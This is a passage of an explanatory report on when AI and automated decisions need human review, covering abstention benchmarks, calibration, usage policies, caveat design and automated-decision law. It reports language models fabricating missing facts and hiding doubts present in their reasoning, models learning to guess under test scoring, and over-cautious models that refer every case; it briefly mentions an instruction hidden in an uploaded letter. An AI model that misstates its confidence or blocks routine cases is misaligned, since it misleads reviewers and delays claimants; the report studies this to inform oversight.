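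Incorrect records cause the same problem. Tan and colleagues disclose that an earlier version of their paper used some accept-or-reject decisions that their software had recorded incorrectly. Correcting them did not change the conclusion, but no confidence score could have revealed the errors while answers were being judged against those same records. An agency has to find such errors by checking its data against another source or asking the person concerned.

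In credit and bail decisions, the outcome being predicted has not happened yet. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a warning about an uncertain prediction then conveys only the model's estimate of its uncertainty, not how well the prediction matches reality. Referring the case to an official does not remove the uncertainty, because the official doesn't know the outcome either.

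Some questions never get a right answer that anyone could record, such as whether a benefit that may soon end counts as anticipated income. A model trained on past rulings might be 95% confident that an official would count the income, but that only means officials usually do. If officials are evenly split, the model's confidence should be low, which is a useful reason to refer the case. An agency can look for such splits by giving the same files to several officials.

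Where officials agree out of habit, no score will flag the question, so the agency has to decide in advance to always send that question to a person. Tan and colleagues recommend this for ethics. Fewer than 4% of the reviews mentioned ethics, so it did little to predict the scores, and their rule never selected it for human rating. Always including ethics required one extra human rating and barely affected accuracy.

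### How referral can widen gaps between groups

Referring uncertain cases usually makes the remaining answers more accurate on average, but some groups benefit much more than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five sets of images and text. In one set, a model judged whether one sentence followed from another. When it answered only the half of cases with the highest confidence scores, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77% to 95% for the next lowest, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

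In another test, on hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model answered fewer cases. This can happen when a model relies on a misleading clue. Jones and colleagues give the example of chest X-rays, where patients with fluid around the lungs often already have a chest tube. A model may learn to look for the tube and confidently clear patients who have fluid but no tube. A system that refers only low-confidence cases would not refer these patients, who most need a diagnosis.

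The gaps shrank considerably when Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any referral. That training requires knowing which group each person in the data belongs to, which agencies often don't record. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, show how to adjust an existing model to keep both disparities and the share of cases it refers within set limits.

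Groups can also differ in how often they get an automated answer. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that confidence cut-offs disproportionately disadvantage small subgroups. Sahoo and colleagues found large differences in coverage, the share of cases answered, between groups of bird photographs, some of which showed land birds over water or the reverse. They set the cut-offs so that the models would answer about 80% of cases. When they measured confidence by the difference between the two highest scores, coverage for the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the average. Using only the highest score reduced this shortfall to between 4 and 6 points but added about two errors per 100 answered cases. On a second set of images, using only the highest score added about four errors per 100 answered cases and reduced the shortfall much less, or not at all.

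A system can refer different groups' cases at similar rates. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a model that predicted students' answers to maths questions withheld between 19% and 22% of its predictions for each of three groups: girls, boys and students of unspecified gender. It withheld a larger share for older students, probably because their questions were harder.

An agency may have to choose between equal error rates and equal coverage, the share of cases the model answers in each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that keeps the error rate in every group below a limit but answers fewer cases from groups in which the model is often wrong. Suppose a lender wants no more than 5% errors in any group, and the model can meet that limit for 80% of established residents but only 40% of recent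 immigrants, who have short credit histories. The immigrants are then three times as likely to wait for a loan officer. Answering 80% of applicants in both groups would end the difference in waiting but give the immigrants more wrong answers.

Sargeant and colleagues argue that such applicants are at a disadvantage when their cases go to officers who cannot see the model's prediction, because they wait longer and their result depends more on which officer they get. They prefer showing the officer the prediction with a warning that it is uncertain, but acknowledge that this may not improve decisions.

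How much a referral hurts someone depends on how quickly and accurately staff then decide the case. If a system may only approve, and it decides fewer cases from one group, more people in that group wait for approvals that others get at once. But if staff are quick and more accurate than the system, the same people may be better off. Jones and colleagues measured errors only among the cases their models answered, so an agency would also need to compare the groups' waiting times and their final error rates once staff have decided the referred cases.

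## How a language model should say that its answer must not be final

A confidence score gives staff a number, while a language model can also explain why a case needs a person, for example because a document is missing or a question has no settled answer. In a consequential case, its output may have to state both that the answer may be wrong and that a person has to make the decision, however good the answer is.

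### Doubt about the case and authority over the decision

Doubt about an answer varies from case to case, and someone can often remove it by finding a fact, but the authority to decide depends on the type of decision. If only an official may refuse a claim, a recommendation to refuse has to go to an official even when the model's confidence is 99.9% and its answer is correct.

| | The answer is reliable | The answer is doubtful |
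|---|---|---|
| Software may settle this type of decision | Issue the decision | Get the missing fact, or refer the case |
| Only a person may settle it | Send it to a person with the reasons | Send it to a person with the reasons and the doubt |

An agency knows in advance which decisions it reserves for people, so it can use ordinary software, rather than the language model, to attach a notice to every such case that the model's answer must not be final. Doubt about a particular file is harder to flag, because it has to come from the model's own output or from statistical methods for measuring uncertainty.

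Confusing a model's confidence in its answer with its authority to decide the case causes problems. If the model writes "it is not certain that she is ineligible" only because it lacks authority, an official may spend an hour looking for a weakness that isn't there. A program that treats high confidence as authority will issue refusals that nobody allowed it to make.

### How often models decline to answer

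*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. In one example, the model is asked for a dog's dose of prednisone, prescribed at 5 mg per kilogram, but isn't told the dog's weight. A model passes if it asks for the weight, expresses uncertainty or declines to answer. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model passes.

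Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions that nobody can answer, and nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions that leave out facts about the patient. The MediQ result is more worrying for benefits offices and clinics, where a file with a missing report poses the same problem. Larger models did hardly any better than small ones.

Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They did worse even on maths problems from which Kirichenko and colleagues had deleted the facts needed to solve them. The models often made up the missing facts and answered anyway. When one of them was allowed to reason for longer, it got more of the answerable questions right but abstained only as often as before, or less.

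The written reasoning often contained doubts that did not appear in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to express this. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted the doubts in the reasoning, they also flagged more questions that did have an answer. Giving the models standing instructions that described when not to answer was simpler and worked better, raising abstention without many more false alarms.

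Another language model marked these responses, and it agreed with human markers only 88% of the time. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are also far behind those of late 2026, so the figures are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it happens now.

Evidence is mixed on whether a model's stated confidence, such as "I am 90% sure", is accurate. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites research in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes models as systematically overestimating their chance of being right. Both can be true because results depend on the type of question and on how researchers ask for the number. Assessing a benefits file is very different from answering a multiple-choice question, so an agency should check a model's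 stated confidence against past cases with known answers, as it would any other confidence score.

### Why models learn to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students facing a hard exam. In early training a model learns to produce plausible text, and it will produce false statements when nothing distinguishes them from true ones. For example, it can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns in the data. This explains why errors arise, but not why later training fails to replace them with "I don't know".

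Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring of tests for language models' tendency to guess when they are unsure. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of doubt. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting doubt earns none, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests end up with models that guess.

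They want to change the scoring of the best-known tests instead of adding new ones for hallucination. In one version, the test tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p is above t, so this way of scoring answers applies Chow's rule. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and a guess with a 60% chance of being right loses an average of 0.6 points. The invented benefits system from earlier should refuse a claim only when the refusal is more than 99.5% likely to be right, so a model trained for that job would have to lose 199 points for a wrong refusal.

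When OpenAI announced the paper, it compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns show their scores per 100 questions under different scoring rules.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if wrong answers cost nothing | Score if each costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| GPT-5 Thinking Mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

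The older model scores slightly higher on accuracy, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. The comparison also shows that developers can get models to decline to answer far more often.

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield replied to Kalai and colleagues on commercial grounds, arguing in The Conversation in 2025 that users would soon abandon a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. He accepts that the economics are different where mistakes are expensive. Mistakes are expensive in a benefits office, but the office will often buy a model that the developer also built for chatbot users.

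Another explanation comes from a proof by Xu and colleagues, described in *The System Hallucination Scale*, that no language model can match the right answer on every possible input. Even if the proof holds, it doesn't show that a model must be confident when it is wrong, because its definition also counts "I don't know" as a mismatch. A third explanation is that human raters prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that training on those preferences teaches models to fabricate.

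Kirichenko and colleagues provide some evidence on this dispute. They tested a family of models called Tülu 3 after each stage of training. On most kinds of question, abstention improved when developers trained the models on sample answers and then on preferences between answers. It fell after the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct. This pattern is more consistent with the argument about scoring than with the one about human preferences, though it comes from only one family of models. The exception was questions with missing context, where abstention dropped sharply in the first stage, perhaps because the sample answers included few such questions.

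### What developers ask of their models

AI companies' published guidelines for their models address this mainly as a matter of expressing doubt. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models to communicate uncertainty whenever it "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and to be more explicit when the stakes are high. It ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Models should normally use phrases such as "I think" instead of percentages unless someone asks for numbers, so an agency that wants to set a numerical cut-off would have to ask for them. OpenAI has since revised the document. For example, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) announced new principles for users under 18.

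The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models has a similar aim. It lists "calibrated" among the honesty traits the company wants, in a passage quoted by thezvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*.

Both documents describe intended behavior, but models don't always behave as intended. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts covering the whole Model Spec. GPT-4o complied with the spec on 72% of them and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Another OpenAI model graded the responses, and most of the prompts were simple everyday requests. Each percentage covers everything from honesty to writing style, so it doesn't show how often a model would point out a missing medical report.

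### What developers require of their customers

Usage policies mostly determine whether a model's output may be final, and they bind the customer rather than the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced new versions in November 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and these areas include insurance, medicine and essential government services.

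Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation before anyone uses it to carry out a decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change it, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. The policy took effect on November 12, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
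| Refusing a benefit or an insurance claim | A qualified person reviews it first | A person reviews it |
| Granting a benefit or paying a claim in full | No review needed, where the law allows | No exemption stated |
| Applying a fixed rule without judgement | Exempt | No exemption stated |
| Criminal justice | No decisions or suggestions | Law enforcement uses need OpenAI's approval |

Anthropic's contract terms allow one-sided automation by exempting favourable decisions. A reduced amount or an approval with conditions doesn't qualify, which closes a loophole. The company is much stricter about criminal justice, where a court could not use its models even for advice on bail.

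Anthropic previously required human review only for outputs that reach consumers, so an agency could have argued that a recommendation to its own caseworkers was exempt. The new rule covers any high-risk recommendation that someone uses to carry out a decision, so that argument no longer works.

The policies still have gaps. Neither company requires customers to measure whether their reviewers catch mistakes, which is the weakness Green found in government rules. OpenAI also doesn't specify when the review has to happen. In the second phase of Utah's prescription pilot, doctors would check renewals only after the pharmacy had received them. This would seem to break Anthropic's policy if the software ran on its models, but it might not break OpenAI's if the software ran on OpenAI's models. Neither policy applies to an agency that runs another developer's open-weight model on its own computers,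 as Colorado's labour department did in its trial.

### How readers respond to caveats

The wording of a caveat can change how often people accept an AI's answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. They seemed to accept fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

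Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated how often a model was right when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's own confidence reduced this overestimation. A reviewer who reads a long, fluent case for refusing a claim may therefore trust it more than she should.

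These experiments support caveats that differ from output to output. A disclaimer that appears on every output can't help a reviewer choose which ones to check. Suppose 5 of 100 outputs are wrong. If all 100 carry the same warning, each has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the system puts a warning on only 10 outputs, 4 of which are wrong, an output with a warning has a 40% chance of being wrong and an output without one has a chance of about 1%.

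People also tend to ignore frequent warnings. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of the drug-safety alerts doctors see when prescribing by computer, and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of the alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct, but a doctor who has dismissed 20 useless alerts may well dismiss the next one unread. This is only indirect evidence about AI disclaimers, but a line of small print at the bottom of a page is probably even easier to ignore than an alert that interrupts a doctor's work.

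### A disability claim with a missing report

In an invented example, a woman with a spinal condition claims a disability benefit. She qualifies if she has worked long enough and can't sit for six hours a day. Her family doctor's letter mentions that a specialist examined her on May 14, but the specialist's report is not in the file. A language model concludes from the file that she could do a desk job, and it recommends refusing the claim.

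A vague disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes. Please check important information" applies equally to every file in the office. An official who sees it doesn't learn that a report is missing from this one, and will probably find out only by reading the whole file. A more useful signal would identify the missing report.

| Part of the signal | Content |
|---|---|
| Status | Waiting for evidence |
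| Missing fact | The specialist's report on the examination of May 14, mentioned in the family doctor's letter |
| What depends on it | Whether she can sit for six hours a day. If the report puts her limit below that, she qualifies |
| What does not depend on it | She has worked for long enough |
| Who should decide | A disability examiner, after asking the specialist for the report |

The official now knows which document to request and doesn't have to recheck the work history. Naming the conclusion that depends on the report also prevents needless delay. If the woman hadn't worked for long enough, the report could not change the result, so the official wouldn't need to wait for it. The refusal would still go to a person because of the rule about authority.

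The status is the only part that other software needs to read. It could have three values: "may issue", "waiting for evidence" and "person must decide". The program that sends out decisions would act only on "may issue", and would stop if the status were missing or unreadable. Suppose the specialist's report shows that the woman can sit all day, and the model now recommends refusal with high confidence. The agency's software would set the status to "person must decide", as it would for every refusal, whatever the model wrote. Neither a mistake by the model nor an instruction hidden in an uploaded letter could therefore produce an automatic refusal.

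This format is a proposal. The experiments on wording and standing instructions support parts of it, but they did not test a status field or how caseworkers respond to one. An agency could run the first test cheaply by copying the method Kirichenko and colleagues used to make maths questions unanswerable. It would take old claims, remove a report that had affected the result, and count how often the model flagged the gap. It would also run the model on complete files to count false alarms.

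Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims lack an important report. If the model holds 90% of those and wrongly holds 8% of the others, it will hold 121 claims, of which 45 are incomplete. Five incomplete claims will get through, and 76 people will wait unnecessarily. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on how quickly staff can release a wrongly held claim.

### How a caveat gets lost between programs

Even a good warning is useless if the next program doesn't read it. Suppose the model writes two careful paragraphs recommending refusal unless the specialist's report shows that the woman can't sit for long. A second program must fill a field that accepts only "approve" or "refuse", so it stores "refuse". A third program uses that value to fill in a standard letter telling her that the medical evidence shows she can work at a desk. An official who opens the case later sees a completed field and a finished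 letter, with no sign of the model's doubt, even though each program worked as its designers intended.

OpenAI's instructions make a model more likely to leave out a warning when another program will use its output. In that case, OpenAI wants the model to return exactly the requested format and to go ahead even if the request is somewhat ambiguous. In one example, a developer asks a model to add labels to some code and return only the code. OpenAI says the model should leave a likely bug in place without mentioning it, though in a chat it should point the bug out.

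A strict output format is useful because an unexpected comment could crash the program that receives it. But it also means that the format's designer decides whether the model can include a caveat. If "approve" and "refuse" are the only permitted values, a model that follows the format must choose one. The agency should therefore add a field to the required format for whether the answer is final. It should then test the whole chain by running old or fictional files with missing reports through it and checking whether any of them produces a letter.

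### Limits of relying on the model

A model often can't tell where its output is going. OpenAI acknowledges that a model built into a developer's software has "no way of knowing" whether there is a separate user. The model may recommend that a caseworker check something when there is no caseworker. The developer can describe the process in the model's instructions, but the description may go out of date. An agency could easily stop reviewing some type of claim without removing the instruction that an official will read every output.

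Developers can also tell a model to leave out its caveats. OpenAI classes the advice on expressing uncertainty as a guideline, which a developer can override implicitly, for example by asking for one-word answers. A developer can also override its rule against misleading people, but only with an explicit instruction. An insurer that wanted fewer referrals might need to change only one line of the model's instructions. The usage policy would still require human review of the insurer's decisions, but the reviewers would no longer see the caveats. Anyone who audits such a system should read the model's instructions as well as its outputs.

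A model can also be too cautious, as doctors in Utah's pilot thought Doctronic's software often was. *Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage from Anthropic's constitution that describes the risks of excessive caution as "just as real" as those of harm or dishonesty. A model that marks every file as "waiting for evidence" will never cause a wrongful refusal, but it delays every case, and its label is no more informative than a standard disclaimer.

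Scoring can lead a model to refer too many cases as easily as it can lead it to guess. If an agency penalises wrong answers and gives no credit for right ones, the model scores best by referring every case. The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose avoids this by giving a point for a right answer and nothing for a refusal to answer. An agency could apply the same idea to referrals by recording how often the fact that the model said was missing really was, and how often finding it changed the decision.

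## Legal limits on fully automated decisions

General laws on automated decisions can cover any software an organisation buys or writes, whereas a developer's usage policy binds only its customers. In the EU, Britain and California, the main rules apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Whether Colorado's new law and the federal guidance for US agencies apply depends instead on how much the AI's output affected the decision.

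### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, is the best-known of these rules. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). The right applies whether the automated system uses fixed rules or machine learning.

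A decision can count as solely automated even if a person signs it. In 2018, Europe's data-protection regulators advised that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having staff routinely approve outputs without any real influence on the result.

Stopping a benefit has a legal effect, and refusing someone a loan or a job usually has a similarly significant effect. Most advertising has neither kind of effect. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, which explains Britain's former version of the article, treats choosing adverts from someone's profile as a decision about them, but says the law restricts that decision only if it has such an effect and no person is involved.

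Software may still decide alone in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Benefits agencies mostly need the second exception, because a claimant who depends on the money is hardly free to refuse consent. Under the other two, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Article 22 also sets stricter conditions for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. When an exception applies, the law is close to the right to contest that Kaminski and Urban proposed.

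The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to let companies use Article 22's contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that Article 22 remains in force.

### When a score counts as the decision

A bank refused a loan to a German applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

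A bank often can't explain how SCHUFA calculated a score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have no claim under Article 22 against SCHUFA, which could explain it. The court wanted to prevent this. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes its concern that companies could otherwise circumvent the article. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also read Article 22 as a ban in principle. The article therefore protects people who never object, including the many who don't know that software refused them.

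Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court relied on the German court's description of the facts, in which a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on the score, and a high refusal rate is an imperfect measure of that reliance. Suppose a bank refuses 950 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 900 of them anyway because of their income and debts, the score changed only 50 decisions. If they would have refused only 300, it changed 650.

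The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether national law authorises this kind of scoring. Its ruling is still a large step towards judging an output by its effect. In *Loomis*, by contrast, Wisconsin's Supreme Court was satisfied if the judge gave independent reasons for the sentence.

### What an explanation has to contain

In a later case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to the CJEU's press release. This suggests that a "significant" effect need not involve much money, although the court was deciding what the customer could learn about the assessment.

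In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company must explain the procedure and principles it applied but need not disclose the algorithm. A formula alone would not be enough, since few people could use it to find a mistake. The court suggested that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result.

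A lender might tell an applicant that she would have been approved if her record had shown no missed payments in 2024. If she missed none, she now knows which entry to dispute. This kind of explanation is much less useful when the data are right but the rule is wrong. A Robodebt claimant who learned that a lower annual income would have produced no debt would still not have known that income averaging had caused the debt.

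Austrian law generally denied people this information if it would endanger a trade secret, according to datenschutz notizen. The CJEU rejected such a blanket exception. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that help decide who gets public benefits, credit or a job. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

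Under Article 14, a system could settle thousands of claims a day without a person deciding each one, as long as staff could monitor it, reverse its decisions and stop it. The rule is stricter for software that identifies people remotely from their faces. In most cases, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on December 2, 2027, for uses such as credit and employment, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

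Systems already in use before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A lender that installs a credit model in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 14 for years by not significantly changing its design, which would discourage the lender from making needed improvements. High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

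### Britain, the American states and federal agencies

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22 in February 2026. Organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions to let software make a significant decision, unless the decision uses sensitive data. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment, contest it and get a human to intervene. Organisations can therefore automate decisions on claims based on income much more freely than decisions on disability claims based on medical records.

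California's rules on automated decisions apply to businesses from January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover software that makes a significant decision without human involvement. A business must tell people about the software beforehand, and generally must either let them opt out or offer an appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. The rules don't cover insurance or public benefits, and they exempt smaller businesses unless those businesses handle or sell a lot of personal data.

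Colorado's law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when an AI's output "materially influences" a decision about a job, loan, home, public benefit or similar matter, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Someone who gets an unfavourable decision can ask for the data behind it, correct factual mistakes and request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

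That last phrase could become a large loophole, and the law has others. It exempts most decisions by healthcare providers and treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to a separate state law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and the legislature budgeted for the equivalent of 0.4 extra employees to do so.

Colorado's law is also due to start on January 1, 2027, but a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, as *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) noted. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that a court order has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. The attorney general adopted detailed rules on November 19, but they were not yet final in early December.

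In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued guidance to federal agencies on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The guidance applies whether or not a person oversees the decision. Agencies had a year to introduce safeguards, including testing, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal, or stop using the system. They can waive some requirements, and the guidance doesn't bind state agencies.

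| Rules | What brings a decision under them | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Significant effect and no real human involvement | In force |
| EU, AI Act Article 14 | High-risk use of AI | Starts December 2, 2027, for most uses |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Significant effect and no meaningful human involvement | In force |
| California | Significant decision without human involvement | Starts January 1, 2027 |
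| Colorado | Output that materially influences the result | Due to start January 1, 2027, with enforcement on hold |
| US federal agencies | AI output that is a principal basis for the decision | Agencies' deadline passed in April 2026 |

### Laws on AI that leave out fixed rules

Several of these laws would not cover Robodebt or MiDAS. Both systems only carried out rules written by people. The AI Act is not meant to cover software of that kind, and the federal guidance has a similar exclusion. California's rules would not apply because they leave out public benefits.

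Colorado's definition of automated technology is broad enough to include fixed rules. But the law excludes activities relating to fraud prevention, and a state could argue that this exclusion covers MiDAS. It also defines a regulated organisation as "a person doing business in Colorado", which may not include a state agency. Of the rules in the table, the GDPR and Britain's version of it are the most likely to apply to systems like MiDAS.

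Some businesses want to narrow Colorado's rules further. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asks the state to exempt tools that apply cut-offs set by people, because such tools "exercise no discretion of their own". They don't, but that is a bad reason to exempt them. MiDAS had no discretion when it treated a missing reply as fraud, and people still needed notice, reasons and a way to challenge the result.

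### Notice, reasons and appeals as error correction

People with a good case can drop out at every step before an appeal succeeds. Suppose 90% of wrongly refused claimants open the letter, 60% of those understand what to dispute, 50% of those manage to appeal, and 80% of the appeals succeed. Appeals then correct about 22% of the errors, even though the people who hear the appeals usually decide correctly.

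Explaining decisions more clearly could help more than improving hearings. If 90% of the people who opened the letter understood it, appeals would correct 32% of the errors. In the invented benefits office, the system gets 4% of cases wrong, and each error costs $5,000 if uncorrected and $1,000 if corrected. The improvement would therefore be worth about $17 per case.

Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed on Colorado's draft rules, argues that human review is of little use unless people can identify the grounds for a decision and investigate what may be wrong. Colorado's law requires the organisation to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language within 30 days, but does not expressly require it to say which fact would have changed the result.

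People who appeal are unlikely to be typical claimants. Someone with a lawyer, a helpful doctor or spare time is more likely to appeal than someone who is ill or has moved house. Claimants may also fear having to repay any benefits they receive while they wait for a ruling.

A low appeal rate is therefore very weak evidence that decisions are accurate. According to KFF, patients and doctors appealed about 12% of the requests that private Medicare plans refused in 2023, and about 82% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. If each successful appeal corrected a mistake, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10% to 98%, because nobody checked the 88% that were not appealed. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because some appeals succeed only after a doctor supplies a missing document.

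A random check of unchallenged refusals can narrow this range. If reviewers examined 400 of them and found 60 wrong, the estimated error rate for all refusals would be about 23%. Michigan carried out a larger check of this kind when it reviewed unappealed fraud findings and reversed most of them. The later hearing available to claimants like Eldridge in *Mathews* protects claimants much less if most people with a good case never ask for it.

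### How a nominal reviewer takes a system outside the law

If human involvement exempts a system, an organisation has a reason to add the cheapest review that will satisfy the regulator. Suppose a Californian lender decides 50,000 applications a year and pays reviewers $40 an hour. Ten minutes of review per application would cost about $333,000 a year, and 20 seconds would cost about $11,000. If nobody finds out how little the reviewers do, the lender can choose the 20-second review and avoid having to offer notices, opt-outs and appeals. Applicants are then worse off than if the lender had admitted that software was deciding.

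Regulators have responded to this problem by setting conditions for meaningful human involvement. Colorado sets out its conditions in its rules on how an employer or other organisation can show that an AI's output did not materially influence a decision.

| What counts | EU regulators' 2018 guidance | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can change the decision | Can make or change the decision | Can conduct an independent review |
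| Knowledge | Competent to change it | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Has expertise in the subject |
| Evidence | Considers all relevant data | Analyses the output and other relevant information | Analyses substantial information besides the output |
| Time | Not specified | Not specified | Has the time reasonably necessary |

Britain's law uses the phrase "meaningful human involvement" and requires organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling. Ministers can also specify by regulation when involvement counts as meaningful. With the Home Office's IPIC tool, for example, a decision falls outside the safeguards for automated decisions if an official's click to accept the recommendation counts as meaningful involvement.

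All these conditions would exclude Cigna's 1.2-second reviews if a regulator saw the records. But like the oversight policies Green criticised, none requires evidence that reviewers catch mistakes. A regulator that checked only whether reviewers had the authority, knowledge, evidence and time could easily approve people who make a good system's results worse, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did.

Staney reports that Colorado also accepts past decisions that departed from the output as evidence of independence. This could tempt an employer to overrule the output in a few close cases just to create such evidence.

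### Regulating by effect

In Colorado, the law can still cover a system when a person reviews its output. ZwillGen notes that a business might argue that an output had no material influence if someone reviewed every case and exercised independent judgement. The adopted rules put the burden of proof on the business. If a hiring manager sees an applicant's score while deciding, the state presumes that the score mattered, even if the manager also interviewed the applicant and read samples of their work. The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence of that review.

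Crenshaw objected to an October draft that presumed an AI's output had influenced a decision when the two were consistent. He argued that this confused correlation with causation and would penalise accurate tools, because a careful reviewer often reaches the same answer independently. He is right that agreement proves little about who decided. But a presumption only determines who has to supply the evidence, and the employer has the records while a rejected applicant usually has none. The presumption does require careful employers to document reviews that were already good.

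Measuring the score's influence directly would be fairer to both sides. An employer could hide the score from managers in a random tenth of cases, much as Dane County did with its bail score. If managers reject 60% of low-scoring applicants when they see the score and 58% when they don't, the score has little influence. If they reject only 35% without seeing it, the score is changing many decisions, however carefully the managers document their work.

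A score that changes many decisions may be correcting managers' mistakes, though, so a law that banned influential outputs could make decisions worse. The test would be better for deciding when people are entitled to notice, reasons and an appeal. Whether the output may be final should depend on separate evidence about its errors and the harm they do.

Colorado's rules also ban AI from assisting with the human review that someone can request after an unfavourable decision. The organisation has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 to finish the review. The ban prevents the same system from influencing both decisions, but it also rules out useful help, such as software that finds a missing document in a long file. The state could test this trade-off by giving reviewers a different tool in some cases and comparing how many mistakes they correct with and without it.
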